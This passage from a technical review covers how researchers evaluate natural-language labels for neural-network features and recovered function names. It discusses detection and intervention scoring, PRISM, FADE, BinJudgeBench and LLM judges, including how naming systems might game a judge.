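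A vague label can even get a high score because the scorer guesses the answer from the excerpts. In detection, the scorer usually sees several excerpts together. If two contain legal citations and the other three are ordinary prose, a capable model might guess that the two unusual ones are the matches. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests don't cover this problem, because they start from a fixed record of where the label applies.

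Researchers can look for vagueness by giving the same label and excerpts to several scorers. The scorers should mostly agree on a label that is merely broad, and make the same mistakes, so disagreement suggests that the label is vague. This test may miss vagueness if the scorers tend to interpret labels the same way.

A simpler approach is to reject vague labels from the start. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to check whether labels fit their features, and instructs it to be cautious about phrases such as "things", "terms" and "important words". The model must also focus on the marked words and give no credit to a label that describes only the topic of the sentence. This should remove many bad labels, but it could also remove an accurate label for a feature that does respond to a topic.

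Recovered function names can be vague as well as broad. Analysts could disagree about whether `process_data` describes a given function at all.

### Features that respond to several things

Some features can't be described well by a single phrase. For example, Anthropic describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The label "academic citations" would be too narrow, and any single phrase that covers all four would also cover much other text. A list of the four would be accurate, but an explainer instructed to find one common theme is unlikely to write it.

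*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) gives each feature five labels. The method collects about 1,000 excerpts of 512 tokens from the top 1% by average activation and clusters them into five groups by embedding similarity. A language model then reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group and writes a label. The feature probably responds to one thing if the five labels are similar in meaning, and to several if they are very different.

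To score a label, the team had a language model write ten texts that matched it, then compared the feature's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The AUROC is the chance that a matching text activates the feature more strongly than a random one. The table compares PRISM with the best competing method for each type of feature.

| Feature type | Best competing method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
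|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of PRISM's five labels, but this comparison favours PRISM because the other methods had only one attempt per feature. The best of five attempts would usually beat a single one even if the labels were no better on average. On average, PRISM's labels have a small advantage at most, and only for GPT-2 XL. When they increased the number of groups, the best label improved and the average got worse, as one would expect if some groups split a single pattern into pieces.

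On Gemma Scope, the average label did worse than chance. PRISM may be a poor fit for SAE features. These features are often active on only a few tokens, so ranking long excerpts by their average activation could miss many of the clearest examples.

Neither the best label's score nor the average score shows whether the five labels together describe the feature. This kind of AUROC also favours narrow labels, because a label that covers only one of several concepts can get a perfect score. A more direct test would count an excerpt as covered if any of the five labels applies, then calculate precision and recall for the five together.

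Without a representative sample of inactive text, that test would favor longer lists. Suppose another feature is active on 100 of 10,000 excerpts, of which 90 are legal citations and ten are recipes. The collection also has 490 recipes on which the feature is inactive. The label "legal citations" has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.95. Adding "or recipes" raises balanced accuracy to about 0.98 but lowers F1 to 0.29. Balanced accuracy rises because the label now covers the last ten active excerpts, while the 490 new errors are only about 5% of the 9,900 inactive excerpts.

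## Testing a label with new inputs and by changing the feature

Researchers can have a language model write text that would expose a bad label, as Kopf and colleagues did for PRISM, instead of searching stored excerpts for it. They can also keep the text the same and strengthen, remove or replace the feature's activation, then check whether the network's output changes as they would expect from the label.

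### Writing text to fit a label

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues used written text to recheck 300 labels from OpenAI's neuron project. They chose the labels at random from those with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which were among OpenAI's best.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. If the neuron stayed inactive on many of these sentences, the label was too broad. To find labels that were too narrow, the team searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether they fitted the label. They checked the results by hand, judged more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

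On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels carried information, but neurons were often inactive on text that matched their label and active on text that didn't. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

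Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between a label's F1 and its simulation score. This is weaker evidence against simulation than it looks, because every label in the sample had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which left little variation to correlate with F1. The low precision is more worrying. OpenAI had tested each label on five of the strongest excerpts and five random ones, and such a sample rarely includes text that would show that a label is too broad.

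The result also depends on how the writer interprets the label. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". One writer might include lasagne and another only mozzarella, and the same label would then get two different scores.

### Broad and narrow labels on written text

In the running example, only a quarter of legal texts activate the feature. If a model wrote legal texts with the same mix, the label "legal text" would have a precision of about 0.25, although it was right 98.5% of the time in the test with random inactive excerpts. A broad label scores much lower on texts written to match it because they all fit the label but most don't activate the feature.

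A test that uses only text written to match a label measures precision and favours narrow labels. The label "Supreme Court citations" would score perfectly because every text written for it would activate the feature, but the test would not reveal that the label misses half of the active excerpts. Huang and colleagues caught such errors only because they also searched the corpus for activating tokens.

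Models that write test sentences from a label also tend to sample only part of what the label covers. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) told the writing model to be literal, to choose sentences it was confident would activate the feature, and not to worry about including every group the label mentioned. Given the label "legal text", such a model might write five courtroom sentences full of case names and none from contracts, which would make the label look better than it is.

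Their pass mark was lenient too. The model wrote five sentences to fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five, so one sentence that activated the feature could be enough. If a feature responds only to citations, and each sentence written for the label "legal text" has a one-in-four chance of containing one, the label would pass about 76% of the time.

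Written tests are better when they include texts just outside the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that writes sentences that should not activate the feature, pairs of sentences that differ only in the supposed trigger, and sentences designed to disprove the label. For a feature that seemed to respond to recorded evidence, the agent wrote about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. The same approach can expose a label that is too narrow. A researcher testing the label "Supreme Court citations" could write citations from lower courts and see whether the feature also activates on those.

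### When the feature is at fault

When a feature doesn't activate on a text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or the feature may activate unreliably on its own concept. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity measure separates these possibilities because it doesn't use the label. GPT-4.1 mini wrote ten texts for each feature, based on 15 excerpts that activate it, and the score is the share of the ten that activate the feature.

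Most features did well. Among 1,347 features of a large Gemma SAE whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but its results don't show this. The true share with low sensitivity could be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had drawn.

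A feature might also have failed to activate because GPT-4.1 mini had written a poor imitation. To check, the team gave raters 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating excerpts and texts written for other features, without telling them which was which. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's activating excerpts, compared with 83% of the real ones. So most of the failed texts were good imitations, and the features still didn't activate on them.

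Early in the project, the team also tried giving the writer an automatically generated label along with the excerpts. The resulting texts were *less* likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. This suggests checking any label that does badly on written text by having a model write a second set of texts from the activating excerpts alone. If only the second set activates the feature, the label is probably at fault, but if neither set does, the problem is probably the feature itself.

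Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000. Even a perfectly worded label would therefore tend to score a little worse in a larger SAE.

### Replacing an activation

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the feature in the way its label suggests. To find out, researchers have to change the feature's activation and observe the model's behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains what the two simplest interventions can establish. If setting the activation to zero makes a behaviour disappear, the feature was necessary for that behaviour under the tested conditions, although another feature might compensate under other conditions. If strengthening the feature produces the behaviour, that suggests the feature is sufficient in that context.

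Huang and colleagues intervened more precisely by swapping an activation between two inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If one neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with the value it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

They found no task in which swapping a single neuron worked, so they swapped groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked a layer's neurons in three ways: by the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept, by how closely their activations tracked words for the concept, and at random. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, neurons chosen by their labels changed the output no more reliably than random ones. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better, and in the first layer the top 20% in that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

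Single neurons may have failed because networks spread information over many neurons, which better labels wouldn't fix. But the labels also failed to identify the groups of neurons that mattered, even though the activations contained enough information to do so, so using the labels to decide which neurons to edit was no better than choosing at random.

Ablation scoring replaces an activation with one predicted from the label. OpenAI introduced the method for language models, and Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted it to image classifiers. They used a second model to predict, from the label alone, how active the neuron should be on each image. They then put the prediction in place of the true activation and measured how much the classifier's error changed:

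$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{label}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x) - L(x)|}$$

Here $L(x)$ is the classifier's normal loss on image $x$, a measure of its error. $L_{\text{label}}(x)$ is the loss with the predicted activation, and $L_{\text{mean}}(x)$ is the loss with the neuron fixed at its average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a label no more useful than the average scores 0.

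On ResNet-50, an image classifier, labels from three earlier methods had average scores between 0.014 and 0.022. Oikarinen and Weng's labels are weighted lists of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile plus 2.60 × ski. The best version averaged 0.073, more than three times the highest earlier average, but it recovered only about 7% of what is lost by fixing the neuron at its average value.

Part of the reason is that most labels describe only a neuron's strongest activations. Out of 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on the classifier, and the top 10% accounted for only 31%. This is probably less of a problem for SAE features, because removing an inactive feature doesn't change the reconstruction.

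Ablation scoring penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow when researchers run it on a representative sample, as Oikarinen and Weng did. A broad label inserts activity where there should be none, and a narrow label removes activity that should be there. But ablation scoring doesn't test whether the label describes the feature's effect. If the label "legal citations" predicted the activations perfectly, it would score 1 whether the feature helped the model write case names or close brackets.

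### Strengthening a feature and reading the output

Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring to test a label's account of the output. The model under study continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer then estimates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

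where $z$ is the label. If "gendered pronouns" has an average log probability of −9 after normal text and −6 after the changed text, the score is 3. Subtracting the second term means that a label gets no credit for fitting text the model would have written anyway.

A strong enough push can force almost any model to repeat one word, which would make the effect very easy to describe. To compare features fairly, Paulo and colleagues adjusted each push until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

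The tests used Gemma 2 9B, with labels written from each feature's effect on next-token probabilities. Real labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features, and SAE features scored higher than those of an untrained SAE. Scores also rose in later layers, which are closer to the output. These controls suggest the score measures something real. But a label's log probability is a sum over its words, so length and phrasing may also affect the score.

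Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Features that were harder to describe by their inputs were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. This doesn't show that labels that predict the input well predict the output badly, because fuzzing used different labels, written from input text.

Testing a label by changing the feature favors broad labels. If strengthening the feature fills the output with legal citations, "legal text" is as true a description as "legal citations", while "Supreme Court citations" fits only some of the output. In tests with written inputs, by contrast, the narrow label does well and the broad one fails.

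### Why one feature can need two labels

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels on both inputs and outputs. For the output test, they gave the model short openings such as "I think" and had it write 12 continuations with the feature strengthened or suppressed. They did the same with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. *SAEExplainer* used nearly the same pair of tests in 2026.

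They also proposed two ways to write labels from a feature's effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for each possible next token. It then gives the explainer the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange strengthens the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method needs to search a large corpus for text that activates the feature.

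The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test for two groups of SAE features. The margins of error are about two to three percentage points.

| Basis of the label | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 small, input test | GPT-2 small, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
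| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| Evidence from all three, one label | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| Three labels joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

The labels based on excerpts were much better on the input test. On the output test, the differences were small, and VocabProj had no advantage for these features. On another group of features, from Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj passed 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for labels based on excerpts. The clearest gain came from giving the explainer all the evidence at once, which improved the input scores even though two of the three sources describe the output.

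Joining three finished labels lowered the input scores considerably. One likely reason is that the writer then based some sentences on the parts about the output, and those sentences didn't activate the feature.

One feature in the study is active on text about competition in business and finance, but strengthening it makes the model write about war. Both descriptions are accurate, and they fit together because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared labels based on excerpts with VocabProj labels for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two labels were similar. In 23% they described different aspects of the feature and gave a fuller account together, in another 23% the VocabProj label was a more general version of the other, and in 13% there was no clear relation.

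This is possible because an SAE uses one set of weights to determine which internal states activate a feature and another to determine the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Later layers determine what that direction does to the output. Training links the two sets of weights, since a feature has to be active where its direction is useful, but it doesn't require one English phrase to describe both what activates the feature and what the feature does. In the running example, a feature that is active on case names might make the model more likely to write a year in brackets. The label "case names" would then pass an input test but fail an output test, and "years in brackets" would do the reverse.

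A label should therefore state whether it describes a feature's input or its effect on the output, and researchers should test whichever one it describes. If they use only the usual input scores, labelers have little reason to investigate effects. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a tool for strengthening features, but the agent rarely used it because doing so didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores.

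A feature's effects on the model's output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used their VocabProj and TokenChange results to write prompts for features that Neuronpedia listed as never active. The prompts activated 62% of the features from one part of the model and 9% from another. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, so these features may still rarely be active in ordinary writing.

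### FADE's four scores

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined written text, stored excerpts and interventions in one evaluation with four scores.

**Clarity** measures whether text written from the label activates the feature. A language model writes the texts, and their activations are compared with those from a large collection of ordinary sentences. The score is $|2A - 1|$, where $A$ is the AUROC, so 0 means no separation between the two groups and 1 means complete separation. Because of the absolute value, neurons that signal a concept by becoming less active can also score high.

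**Responsiveness** uses 500 stored sentences. Fifty come from those that activate the feature most strongly, and the rest are split equally among four ranges of activation. A language model rates each sentence 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the label. Puri and colleagues drop the sentences rated 1 and apply the same formula to the others.

**Purity** measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept, using the same ratings. The researchers rank the sentences from highest to lowest activation. For each sentence that fits the label, they calculate the share of sentences ranked at or above it that fit, then average these shares. A feature that also responds strongly to something else scores lower.

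**Faithfulness** measures how far changing the feature can add the concept to the output. The model continues 50 texts for 30 tokens each, with the activation multiplied by factors from −50 to 50. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share for any factor, the score is

$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

If the share rises from 10% to 40%, faithfulness is 0.33.

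The next table applies the four scores to the running example. It assumes that a quarter of the texts written for "legal text" contain a citation, that Supreme Court cases are spread evenly over the activation strengths, and that strengthening the feature adds a citation to 40% of continuations, half of them to the Supreme Court. Ties count as half a win. (The printed formula for clarity gives ties no credit. Taken literally, it would give a label whose texts never activated an SAE feature a perfect score.)

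| Label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "legal citations" (right) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| "legal text" (broad) | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| "Supreme Court citations" (narrow) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The broad label scores low on clarity, and the narrow one scores low on purity. The broad label would also score low on purity if the sentences were a representative sample. Its purity on all 10,000 excerpts would be only about 0.28, but oversampling the strongest activations raises it to 0.85. The same pattern appears in one of the study's real features, which responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because texts about ordinary belts didn't activate the feature.

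For each type of label, Puri and colleagues evaluated about 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. These are the averages for an SAE with about 16,000 features.

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Most distinctive words in active excerpts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tokens the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
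| Puri and colleagues' explainer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The team's own labels did best on the three input scores, although the team had used the same evaluation to refine the prompts. As in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests on Gemma, labels taken from the output described the output better. Differences of a few hundredths in faithfulness mean little, since another table in the same paper gives both Neuronpedia's labels and the team's own 0.17 instead of 0.21. Purity scores also vary when researchers repeat the measurement.

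With an SAE four times as large, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 for the team's labels and from 0.43 to 0.29 for Neuronpedia's. Labels for ordinary neurons had higher clarity (0.67) but lower purity (0.61), and their faithfulness was only 0.01. The researchers conclude that SAE features respond to more specific things and so need more precise labels. Imprecise labels are probably the main cause of the reduced clarity. Low feature sensitivity could also reduce it, but Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity above 0.9 in SAEs of the larger size.

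Clarity rose with a better explainer, from 0.39 for a very small Llama model to 0.61 for GPT-4o. It also rose from 0.56 to 0.60 when the explainer read 50 excerpts instead of five. High simulation scores did not reliably predict the other qualities. For one set of Llama 3.1 neurons, the 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

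Faithfulness is the weakest of the four scores. It uses the best result from several factors, so random variation can only push it up, and it has no control in which the researchers strengthen some other feature. It also can't detect the effect of a feature that suppresses an already rare concept. To save money, Puri and colleagues measured faithfulness only when clarity and responsiveness were both at least 0.5. A feature like the one that promotes words about reputation has no simple input pattern, so it could fail that requirement and not be given the only test suited to it.

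### Running code and testing names

Someone who decompiles a function can check the recovered code by compiling it and running it on the same inputs as the original binary. Any difference in the results reveals an error. This test can't check the function's name, because renaming `sub_401B20` to `handle_options` or `delete_files` doesn't change what the program does.

An analyst can test a specific function name by working out what it implies. A function called `sort_list` should return its input in order, which the analyst can check by running it on a few unsorted lists. A vague name like `process_data` implies almost nothing that can be tested. A language model does the same job when it writes text to fit a feature's label. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that the result depends on how the name or label is interpreted.

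Analysts can also disable a function and see what stops working, much as researchers remove a feature. If the program can no longer connect to its server, the function was necessary for the connection. But if the function only reads the server's address from a file, `read_config` is still the right name.

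## Grading by a language model

An analyst can test a name like `sort_list` by running the function, but this takes time and needs a program that still works. A quicker method is to give a language model the function's code, the proposed name and a rubric describing what each grade means, then ask it for a grade. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge.

In detection or simulation, a scorer makes predictions from the label, and researchers compare them with recorded activations. A language model acting as a judge instead sees the evidence and rates how well the label fits it. Researchers have no measurement to check that rating against, so they usually check whether judges agree with experts.

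### Grading with the original name in view

In *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to grade recovered variable names. Measures based on shared words would miss, for example, that `wait_sec` and `timeout` mean nearly the same thing.

GPT-4 received the decompiled function with the original variable names filled in, and a list pairing each original name with the proposed one. It first summarised the function and explained both names in each pair, then gave the proposed name two grades from 1 to 5. The context grade covered the general domain, such as networking or graphics, and the semantics grade covered what the variable holds, such as a length or an error message.

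Grading context and semantics separately shows when a name is vague. Suppose the original name is `ip_hdrlen`, the length of an internet packet's header, and the proposal is `length`. The proposal gets a 3 for context because it leaves out the original's domain. It can still get a 4 for semantics, because it correctly describes what the variable holds and the rubric allows that score for vague names. A name from an unrelated domain gets a 1 or 2 for context. Vague names therefore lose points but still rank above misleading ones, as most analysts would want.

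Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 1,632 names from 500 functions. More than half of the names from their own system, GenNm, received at least a 4 on each scale, and the context grades were higher than the semantics grades. To justify the method, they cite evidence that GPT-4's grades for summaries of decompiled code match human judgement better than automatic measures do. This supports grading names only indirectly. The printed prompt is also inconsistent, since it introduces the semantics scale with 1 as the best grade and then describes 5 as the best. GPT-4 probably followed the detailed descriptions, but some grades could have been reversed.

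This kind of judge needs the original names, so it is no help with malware or closed firmware.

### Grading without the original name

Shang and colleagues tested whether judges can grade without the original. Their benchmark, BinJudgeBench, contains 411 proposed function names with grades from experts. The functions come from 51 GNU projects, which the team compiled for six processor types at four optimisation levels. Eight systems, including older specialised ones such as SymLM and general models such as GPT-4o, proposed the names. The team drew 385 names at random and added 26 to cover every combination of system, processor type and optimisation level.

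The experts were three of the researchers, each with more than three years' experience of reverse engineering. They gave each name one overall grade from 1 to 5, based on whether it is correct, helps an analyst, and is both natural and distinctive. The rubric describes the grades roughly as follows.

| Grade | Description of the name |
|---|---|
| 5 | Accurate, specific and natural; clearly separates the function from similar ones |
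| 4 | Correct but slightly generic |
| 3 | Basically correct but too broad; could partly mislead |
| 2 | Only weakly related to the function, with obvious errors |
| 1 | Unrelated or meaningless |

After discussing ten examples, the experts graded the rest independently. Their agreement was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. They met to settle the grades of 73 names whose highest and lowest grades differed by at least two points. For the other names, they used the most common of the three grades. The average final grade was only 2.42, which means that many of the names were poor.

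Nine language models then graded the same names. They saw the stripped, decompiled code and the proposed name, but not the original name or the source code. The experts had the source code, so they could sometimes spot mistakes that the models could not.

Shang and colleagues measured agreement between judges and experts with Kendall's correlation, which compares every pair of names. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that judges and experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 69% then means they order about 85% of pairs the same way. This conversion is rough because ties are common with only five grades.

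| Measure | Uses the original name? | Reads the code? | Kendall correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (embeddings of individual words) | Yes | No | 36.0% |
| SentenceBERT (embedding of the whole name) | Yes | No | 43.9% |
| Token F1 | Yes | No | 48.5% |
| METEOR (shared words, stems and synonyms) | Yes | No | 50.0% |
| Weakest judge, Phi-4 | No | Yes | 48.6% |
| Average of nine judges | No | Yes | 61.6% |
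| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | No | Yes | 69.0% |
| BinJudge | No | Yes | 73.5% |

(The text of the paper gives a Kendall correlation of 60.4% for another overlap measure, ChrF++. That is its Spearman correlation. Its Kendall correlation is 47.6%.)

Most language-model judges agreed with the experts more closely than any traditional measure did, even though those measures used the original names. This is good evidence for using a judge when no original name exists. But a small model like Phi-4 did no better than counting shared words.

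The reported result for each judge is also slightly inflated. Shang and colleagues tried every model with three kinds of prompt and three levels of randomness, then reported the combination that agreed best with the experts over function names and two other tasks. The average correlation on function names over all 81 combinations of model, prompt and randomness was about 57%. The prompt made a large difference for some models. Gemini's correlation was 69.0% when the prompt included an example for each grade, but 57.2% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Someone setting up a new judge without expert grades wouldn't know which prompt to choose.

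BinJudge, a small neural network, chooses the combination automatically. It reads the code and predicts which of the 81 combinations will grade that function best at a low cost. The team trained it on expert grades for four fifths of the benchmark and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every name had been in a test set. The correlation was 73.5%, compared with 70.3% for the best single combination, at 7% of the cost. With 411 names, some of the three-point gain could be due to chance, but the saving is clear.

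A router that always picked the combination whose grade was closest to the experts' would reach a correlation of about 93%, which Shang and colleagues treat as the upper limit for a router. Any real router will probably fall far short of this, because with 81 combinations and only five possible grades, at least one combination will often match the experts by luck, and no router could predict which.

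Three of the nine judges had also proposed some of the names, so they might have favoured their own. Shang and colleagues found that these three agreed with the experts about equally well on their own names and on other models' names, and concluded that they did not favour their own. But this test can't detect a uniform bonus. If a judge added one point to each of its own names, the order of those names and their correlation with the experts' ratings would stay the same. A better test would compare the average grade a judge gave its own names with the average it gave other models' names that the experts had rated equally.

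### Do judges penalise vague names?

The rubric describes a good name as distinctive, but it allows a 4 for a "slightly generic" name and a 3 for one that is "too broad". A broad name like `process_data` would therefore get a middling grade if it accurately described the function.

The benchmark can't show whether the judges apply this part of the rubric, because it has only one overall grade per name, and most of the differences in grade could come from correctness. Suppose the experts give 60 wrong names a 1, 20 broad names a 3 and 20 specific names a 5. A judge that ignored vagueness might give the wrong names a 1 and all the others a 5. Its Kendall correlation with the experts, with the usual adjustment for ties, would be 93%.

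A direct test would be to take names that the experts graded 5 and make them vaguer, for example by shortening `get_user_name` to `get`. If a judge's grades hardly fell, the judge would be no use for detecting vague names. This would be equivalent to Oikarinen and colleagues' extra-labels test for features.

A judge's score for distinctiveness is also limited by its input. The score should reflect whether the name separates the function from similar ones, but the judge receives only one function and has to guess from general experience what the rest of the program contains. For example, `handle_options` is precise in a program that handles command-line options in one place, but vague in one with 20 functions that each handle different options. The code of a single function may not reveal which kind of program it came from.

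### Plausible names that the code does not support

The judges' average grade differed from the experts' by at least two points for 70 of the 411 names, compared with 18 of 411 function summaries. Shang and colleagues inspected 100 such cases from all three of their tasks. In 34, the code lacked helpful clues such as text strings or calls to known library functions. In 14, the judge needed information from elsewhere in the program, and in 12 it had rewarded fluent output that the code didn't support.

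The experts' disagreements do not help identify these cases. Of the 70 names, 12 were among the 73 on which the experts had originally differed by two points or more, almost exactly the overlap expected by chance. On the other 58, the experts largely agreed with each other, but the judges were far off.

The team also selected 100 fluent-seeming outputs from those the experts had graded 1 or 2. Judges graded these above 3 in 59.0% of cases, compared with 46.7% for all the outputs with low expert grades. The difference came mainly from function names. Shang and colleagues call this a slight but acceptable bias towards fluency.

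The 46.7% is more worrying than the difference, because it means judges gave a fairly high grade to almost half of the outputs the experts considered poor. A judge can be too generous and still put names in roughly the right order, so the correlations don't reveal this. This generosity matters when an analyst uses a cut-off. Suppose 60 of 100 names are poor, and the judge gives more than a 3 to 28 of them and to 36 of the 40 better ones. An analyst who kept every name above 3 would have 64 names, 44% of them poor. The actual share for function names may differ, because the 46.7% also includes the other two tasks.

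### Can a naming system game the judge?

Magin, Wache and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Evaluation of Software Understanding*, argue that readability ratings are easy to game. They call a measure hard to game if it can improve only when the thing it is supposed to measure improves. They imagine a decompiler that outputs the same one-line "hello world" program for every input. People and language models would both find its output very readable, but it would be useless for understanding any other program.

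People would soon notice that this decompiler was misleading them, but names can mislead in the same way. A tool could replace the placeholder `param1` with `server_address` when the value isn't a server address. The wrong name would make the code look more readable while leaving an analyst with a worse understanding of it.

A judge can compare the name with the code, which Shang and colleagues consider one of the main advantages of LLM judges. This resolves the "hello world" example, because a judge that sees a sorting routine should reject a name about printing a greeting. It also resolves some cases like `server_address`. If the function passes the value to a library call that opens a file, the judge can see that the name is wrong.

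However, the function might only pass the value to another unnamed function. The code would then be consistent with `server_address`, `file_path` and many other names, and the judge would have to rely on how plausible each one sounds. BinJudgeBench suggests this is a real problem, since missing clues were the most common cause of large disagreements with the experts. So the reply works only when the code contains enough evidence, and the cases without it would be the easiest to exploit.

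Training a naming system to get high grades would probably make this worse. It could learn to propose confident, specific names for the functions where the judge can't check them. The names in BinJudgeBench came from systems trained for other goals, so a judge's 69% correlation with experts might not hold for a system trained on that judge's grades.

A judge that sees the original name, like the one Xu and colleagues used, would be harder to fool because it could compare `server_address` with what the developer wrote. Magin and colleagues accept that similarity to the source code is hard to game, but point out practical problems with measuring it. They instead propose asking a reader to pick the right function name from several.

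### Grading feature labels

A language model grades feature labels in much the same way as function names, but it reads text excerpts instead of code. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, grade how well a feature's label fit the text that activated the feature. A grade of 0 meant that the label was irrelevant to the text, 1 that it was only vaguely related, 2 that it was loosely related to the highlighted words, and 3 that it cleanly identified them.

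Scaling Monosemanticity first used a language model to grade how well about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including the Golden Gate Bridge one, fitted the features' labels. Strong activations fitted very well, and weaker ones less so. These four features were chosen because their meanings were simple, but the paper also graded random features and random neurons, and the random features scored significantly higher than the neurons.

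Templeton and colleagues call this a test of specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. Although it tests the specificity of the feature, it measures only the recall of the label. In the running example, Claude might give "legal text" a 2 for being only loosely related to the highlighted words, but the test leaves out the 300 legal texts that don't activate the feature.

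The researchers knew they also needed to check whether text that fits the label activates the feature. They found this hard to measure because it requires an unbiased way to produce text about a concept. As a basic check, they tested the feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The feature was more active on average than any other in every language they show. This makes it less likely that the label is too broad, but one article is a very small sample of text about the bridge.

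### A filter for vague labels

*SAEVerbalizer* uses a judge to filter training data. It trains a language model to write a label from a feature's direction, without any excerpts, using examples from Neuronpedia. Before building the filter, the team checked 200 random features of one Gemma 3 SAE by hand. For 155 of them, the strongest excerpts showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label.

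The judge, an open model called Qwen3-30B, decides whether a feature's label fits the marked words in each excerpt. It also grades, from 1 to 5, how consistent the marked words are with each other and how specific the label is. In the first round, which uses up to 12 excerpts, a label like "sentence endings" can get at most a 2 for specificity unless it names a more concrete pattern in the marked words. To pass, a label must fit at least three quarters of the excerpts and get at least a 3 on both grades. The second round uses up to eight excerpts and requires at least a 4 on both grades. If there are eight excerpts, the label must fit at least seven.

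Separate grades improve on BinJudgeBench's single overall grade because a label's truth can't offset its vagueness. The team inspected 50 of the labels that passed and found them generally consistent with the excerpts. This suggests that the filter removes many bad labels, but the inspection didn't measure how many good ones it rejects, because all 50 had passed.

### What the judge does not see

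This filter uses the strongest excerpts Neuronpedia had stored and no inactive text. The judge can flag the label "important words" as vague from its wording, but it can't test whether "legal text" is too broad, because that depends on whether other legal texts activate the feature.

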